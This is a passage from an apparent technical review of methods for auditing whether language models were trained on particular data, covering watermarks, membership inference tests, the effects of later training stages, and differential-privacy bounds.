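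The rank bound could avoid this problem. The owner could draw the key at random from a million candidates, score the same outputs with all of them, and claim that the data was used only if the real key scores highest. The false positive rate would then be at most one in a million, whether or not the tokens are independent, and the test would need no extra queries.

TRACE's test works only if the prompts don't contain the watermark. For datasets without long answers, TRACE prompts the model with watermarked text and asks it to continue. A model that never trained on the data could then score above 0.5 by repeating phrases from the prompt. TRACE's check on unmarked models didn't cover those datasets.

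Rewording the data can also make it less useful. Most of the models fine-tuned on reworded data performed about as well as those fine-tuned on the originals, but Phi-3's word overlap with the reference answers to medical questions fell from 0.30 to 0.17. The reworded records scored 0.85 to 0.91 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Such changes may be acceptable in customer-service replies, but poets and newspapers are unlikely to accept them.

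### Invisible characters

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) mark documents with Unicode characters that computers store but don't display, so the visible text stays the same. Each mark has a cue of 20 characters and a reply of 12. The method splits a document into alternating chunks. It repeats most of the cue between the words of one chunk, and the end of the cue followed by the reply between the words of the next.

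The owner tests a model by giving it a chunk with the full cue and checking whether the output contains the reply. The reply isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it from there. The test needs only text output.

The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with LoRA for three passes over 1,000 documents. In each set, 40 documents carried a mark, except for Mistral on blog posts, where 60 did. They tested five marks in each setting, then repeated the test with 99 unused marks placed in the same documents. The score is the number of prompts that produced the reply, averaged over three runs.

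| Model and documents | Average score of the five real marks | Lowest | Highest | All 99 unused marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, blog posts | 48 | 39 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral, poems | 35.2 | 32 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral, news | 51.9 | 0 | 110.7 | 0 |
| Llama 2, blog posts | 27.6 | 16 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, poems | 30 | 0.37 | 36 | 0 |
| Llama 2, news | 141.9 | 86.5 | 169.5 | 0 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a true positive rate of 96.7% at a false positive rate of 0%, because 29 of the 30 real marks scored above zero. One of the 29 averaged only 0.37, so it must have scored zero in at least one run, and a single audit could have missed it.

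The 0% is an observed rate; the test guarantees only that the rate is at most 1%. With 99 alternatives, the real mark is one of 100 candidates, so a mark the model has never seen has at most a 1% chance of ranking first. The true rate is probably far below 1%, because there are about 10²⁵ possible replies and a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by accident. That estimate depends on a judgement about how models behave, whereas the 1% limit follows from the random draw alone.

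The team's estimate of how often the test misses a mark is much too low. For Mistral on news, they calculated a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ that none of the prompts would produce the reply, yet one of the five marks in that setting scored zero. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, but a model that hasn't learned a mark will fail on all of them.

The models produced the reply much more often when more documents carried the mark. With Mistral on news, 3.9% of prompts produced it when 30 articles were marked, 29.8% with 40 articles and 77.2% with 50. Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect, even when marked ones made up only 0.25% of the data. When the data also contained marks from other owners, with up to 50 different marks in total, the models generally reproduced the replies more often. The results cover only LoRA, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the method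 works for pretraining or for all full fine-tuning.

### Lost marks and copied marks

An owner has to mark the data before releasing it. Marking a new edition of a book doesn't change the unmarked copies already in circulation, and a model trained on one of those will show no trace of the mark.

Invisible characters survived six public data-cleaning pipelines, as well as typing errors and conversion to lower case. But a developer who knows about them can delete them with a simple filter. Paraphrasing the text with another model, or translating it into another language and back, removed every mark. Rewording should also weaken TRACE's watermark, since it replaces the word choices that carry it. Of 130 invisible characters, at most 20 survived in a PDF, and ChatGPT's web interface reproduced only 32. All these losses lead to missed detections but don't make false accusations more likely.

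A mark doesn't show where the developer got the text. If a blogger republishes a marked article and a developer trains on the blog, the model will respond to the mark even though the developer took nothing from the owner's site. Someone could also deliberately insert a known mark into unrelated data, and Li and colleagues' method doesn't prevent this. An owner who licenses a private dataset to several customers can narrow down the source by giving each customer a different mark.

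### Proving that the mark came first

An owner could also cheat. In every model, 1,000 of the billion nine-digit numbers rank in the top 1,000, so anyone who can query the model can find one and claim to have published it. The bound is valid only if the owner chose the mark before seeing the model.

Li and colleagues have a trusted third party issue a set of candidate marks. The owner picks one at random and records a cryptographic commitment to it. A common way to do this is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the mark. When the owner later discloses the mark, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the mark is a nine-digit number, it needs a long random string added before hashing, because otherwise someone could hash all billion numbers to find it.

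The owner should also fix the rest of the test in advance, including the prompts, the score and the value of k, and should correct for the number of marked datasets tested.

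## What does it show when no gap is found?

A missing gap is harder to interpret than a gap above a well-calibrated threshold, which supports the conclusion that the developer used the data. When there is no gap, the developer may not have used the data, training may have left little trace, or the test may be too weak to detect the trace. Calibration can't distinguish these cases because it only limits how often the test flags non-members, so Cooper and colleagues don't count a score below their threshold as evidence against memorisation. A tester who also knows how often the test detects members can conclude more from a missing gap.

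### Weighing a negative result

The likelihood ratio of a negative result compares how often the test misses members with how often it correctly clears non-members:

likelihood ratio = (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).

The odds of membership after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The Error Zone results for GPT-2 on XSum, where the fine-tuning method made a large difference, can serve as an example, with a tester who starts with a 50% probability that a text is a member.

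| Fine-tuning method | TPR at 1% FPR | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Probability of membership after a negative | After a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.6% | 0.18 | 15% | 99% |
| LoRA | 1.5% | 0.995 | 49.9% | 60% |

The same negative result is fairly strong evidence in the first case but no evidence in the second. An outsider who considers both methods equally likely arrives at a probability of 37%.

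Testing many records helps, but only if the test has some sensitivity. A tester checking 1,000 records should expect about 826 flags after full fine-tuning on them, 15 after LoRA and 10 if the developer used none of them. Exactly ten flags would practically rule out full fine-tuning with these settings. If errors on different records are independent, the same result would lower the probability of LoRA fine-tuning only from 50% to 28%.

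A tester can estimate the test's sensitivity by fine-tuning a similar public model on the texts and running the same test on it. The estimate is only useful if the developer trained their model in a similar way, so it makes sense to try several training settings.

Whether a gap is found also depends on the test. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on instruction data and tested it on randomly held-out records. With 10,000 training examples, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80 on its own and 0.82 when they compared the model with its base model. With 100,000 examples, the AUCs were 0.50 and 0.73. Without a reference model, a tester would have missed the trace left by the larger training set. Using Llama 3.2 3B as the reference instead gave almost the same results.

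### Partial use and reworded data

A gap is harder to detect when the developer trained on only part of the dataset. If the developer used a quarter of the records, the difference between the average scores of suspect and control records is a quarter of what it would be had they used them all. The tester then needs about 16 times as many records to get the same test statistic.

The reference-model method of Zhou and colleagues takes a majority vote, so we would expect it to fail when the developer used only about half of the records. Suppose 90% of the used records and 10% of the unused ones test positive. If the developer used half of the dataset, 50% of all records test positive and the vote could go either way. If the developer used a quarter, only 30% test positive and the vote would be negative. Zhou and colleagues say the method fails below half, but 50% was the smallest share they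 tested, and the method still detected most models at that level. They argue that using a small subset hardly counts as using the dataset, though an owner would probably disagree if that subset contained their most valuable records.

The team also tried to evade this method by changing the sampling temperature and, in a second experiment, by removing seemingly informative records before training, but it still detected every model. The evader had to guess which records were informative using different reference models, and mostly guessed wrong.

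Rewording the training data hides membership better than rewording the answers, which didn't defeat this method either. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) had three language models paraphrase five kinds of text, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on the paraphrases, and tested it with the original wording. The strongest test, which compares the model's loss with a reference model's, had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.92 after training on the originals and 0.67 to 0.75 after training on the paraphrases. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members it caught fell from 12–20% to 3–8%. After full fine-tuning on paraphrases, AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8.

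Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests are not sufficient evidence on their own in a copyright dispute. They also argue that the models still learned the content of the paraphrased texts, but their evidence for this is weak. Language models acting as judges gave an average score of 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 before any fine-tuning. Training on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points, so this measure can't show much about what the models learned from the paraphrases. Scoring several paraphrases of each text might also recover part of the trace left by training, and the team suggests this for future work.

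### Output filters and refusals

Filters and refusals change what the tester sees without changing the model's weights. If a service blocks every response that contains 50 consecutive tokens from a protected book, an extraction test will find no such passages however much the model has memorised. Instruction training similarly made the books that Llama 3.1 405B had memorised harder to extract.

Refusals can also distort an average. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the prompts for candidate texts and its answers to the rest average 0.5 for similarity, while it answers every control prompt and averages 0.3. Counting refusals as zero lowers the candidate average to 0.2, which reverses the gap. Leaving refusals out gives 0.5, which is still too low if the refusals mostly block the closest matches. The tester should therefore report refusal rates for both groups.

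Direct measurements of how much filters weaken membership tests are hard to find. The closest is in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that altering a model's responses after generation weakened the evidence in the text.

### Later training stages

Reinforcement learning can hide the trace of earlier fine-tuning. In the form commonly used for maths and code, the model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

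In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included half of the questions from six benchmarks, then trained it on other questions with reinforcement learning. After the reinforcement learning, the average AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for a test that uses a reference model and from 0.75 to 0.61 for the loss test. With more reinforcement learning, the loss test dropped to about chance.

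The model kept much of the benefit of having seen the questions. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 8.8 percentage points higher on the benchmarks than a model fine-tuned without those questions. Afterwards, it still led by 5.0 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker trace to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. When they removed clipping, the loss test's AUC fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14. Simple forgetting doesn't explain the effect, because four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on other data didn't hide the trace. The researchers scored the model's own answers, since outsiders rarely have the reasoning text used in training. A tester who has that text might do better.

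Even when fine-tuning is the last stage of training, a reasoning model may show little trace of it. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on benchmark questions with worked solutions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most tests for detecting the training questions did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen, so the training questions didn't stand out.

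### Preference and reinforcement learning data

Each record in preference training contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The preferred response doesn't have to become more probable in absolute terms, so a loss test may have nothing to detect.

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B in three stages on about 2.5 million examples. The table shows the AUC of Min-K%++, which had the highest average of the 12 tests in their main comparison. Each figure comes from 250 members and 250 non-members, so chance alone can move it by about 0.05.

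| Stage | Training examples | Maths | Code | Following instructions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15 million | 0.510 | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.618 |
| DPO | 260,000 | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 0.544 |
| Reinforcement learning | 170,000 | 0.529 | 0.437 | 0.528 | 0.470 |

The more effective tests in *OLMo-Detect* also averaged 0.50 on DPO data. But neither benchmark included a test designed for preference records. One such test, PREMIA, checks whether training raised the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected response's:

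score = (preferred, after / before) − (rejected, after / before).

The poor results on DPO data may therefore be partly due to unsuitable tests.

Reinforcement learning data poses a different problem, because a record may contain only a question and a way to check the answer. With no reference response to compare, the tester has to look for changes in behaviour. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), Qwen2-7B solved 17.0% of its training questions and 8.8% of the held-out ones after reinforcement learning. This gap of 8.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9) was up from 0.9 before training. Tests based on the probability of the reference answer found little signal.

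In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model repeats its reasoning when asked for a different answer. In their test, Self-Critique, they show the model its first answer, ask for a different one, and compare the model's uncertainty at each token of the two answers. The model tends to repeat its reasoning on questions from the training data. Self-Critique's average AUC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while perplexity and the Min-K% tests scored between 0.42 and 0.53.

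This advantage didn't carry over to the newer benchmarks. Self-Critique averaged 0.50 on the reinforcement learning data in *WildTrace* and 0.47 on the DPO and reinforcement learning data in *OLMo-Detect*. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a text-only test that measures how similar the sampled solutions are. It averaged 0.51 in *WildTrace*.

Detection is easier with more access. Liu and colleagues compare a model with its version from before reinforcement learning, measuring how often each succeeds and how much their answers differ. They reached an AUC of about 0.8, but in their main experiments they assumed access to the weights and to labelled examples from the same task. Detection was weakest on questions the earlier version could already solve, because training had little left to change.

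One result seems to conflict with this. On two sets of maths problems used for OLMo 2's reinforcement learning, the more effective tests in *OLMo-Detect* had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.74. However, an earlier training stage had also included problems from GSM8K, the source of the first set, and the same tests reached 0.88 on that stage's data. The trace may therefore come from before the reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* attributes the high scores to the type of data, since curated maths problems were easy to detect at more than one stage.

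### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can guarantee that the gap for a single record is small. A training procedure has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if the following holds for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models:

P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ.

Let S be all the models on which a membership test would flag the record. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

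TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a membership test with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% can have a true positive rate (TPR) of at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%. This limit applies to every possible test, including one that uses the model's weights. A negative result from even the best test would lower a 50% probability of membership only to 49.6%. With ε = 3, the limit on the TPR rises to about 20%. With ε = 5, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer restricts the test at this FPR.

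DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, caps the length of each record's gradient to limit how much one record can change the model. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, which hides most of the record's remaining influence.

A record-level guarantee protects a person less well if they contributed several records. For someone with ten records, ε = 1 becomes ε = 10, which offers almost no protection. A user-level guarantee covers everything one person contributed, but usually needs more noise. A record-level guarantee also doesn't hide the use of a whole dataset, so a watermark spread over thousands of records may still be detectable.

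The noise makes learning harder, especially with small datasets, which need relatively more of it for the same ε. Ertan and colleagues describe the typical drawbacks as less useful models, careful tuning and difficulty with large models. For preference training, however, the newer *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary DPO across several benchmarks and model families. Its privacy guarantee applies to individual records, and it leaves user-level protection to future work.

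*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested models on 1,000 preference records from their training data and 1,000 held-out ones. Differentially private fine-tuning didn't protect the records sufficiently, while training on private synthetic data brought the membership inference AUC close to chance. The differential privacy bound allows a lot of leakage when ε is large, so the first finding is consistent with it.

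### Why audits give lower bounds

A privacy audit runs membership tests on a model to estimate how much it leaks. A successful test shows that the leakage is at least a certain size, which we can calculate by rearranging the bound:

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR).

On GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, SPV-MIA identified 17.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, so ε was at least about 2.9 if we ignore δ. The later test by Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3% at the same FPR, which raises the lower bound to 4.2. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 14.0%, which raises the bound to 4.9. The training was the same each time, so the higher bounds came from better measurement. These figures are rough, because ε describes a training procedure and the tests used a single trained model.

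A low audit result doesn't put an upper bound on leakage, because a better test could raise the estimate. An upper bound requires a proof about the training procedure. An audit can still show that a privacy claim is false. If a developer claims ε = 1 but an auditor reliably catches 10% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, the true ε is at least 2.3, so either the proof or the software contains a mistake.
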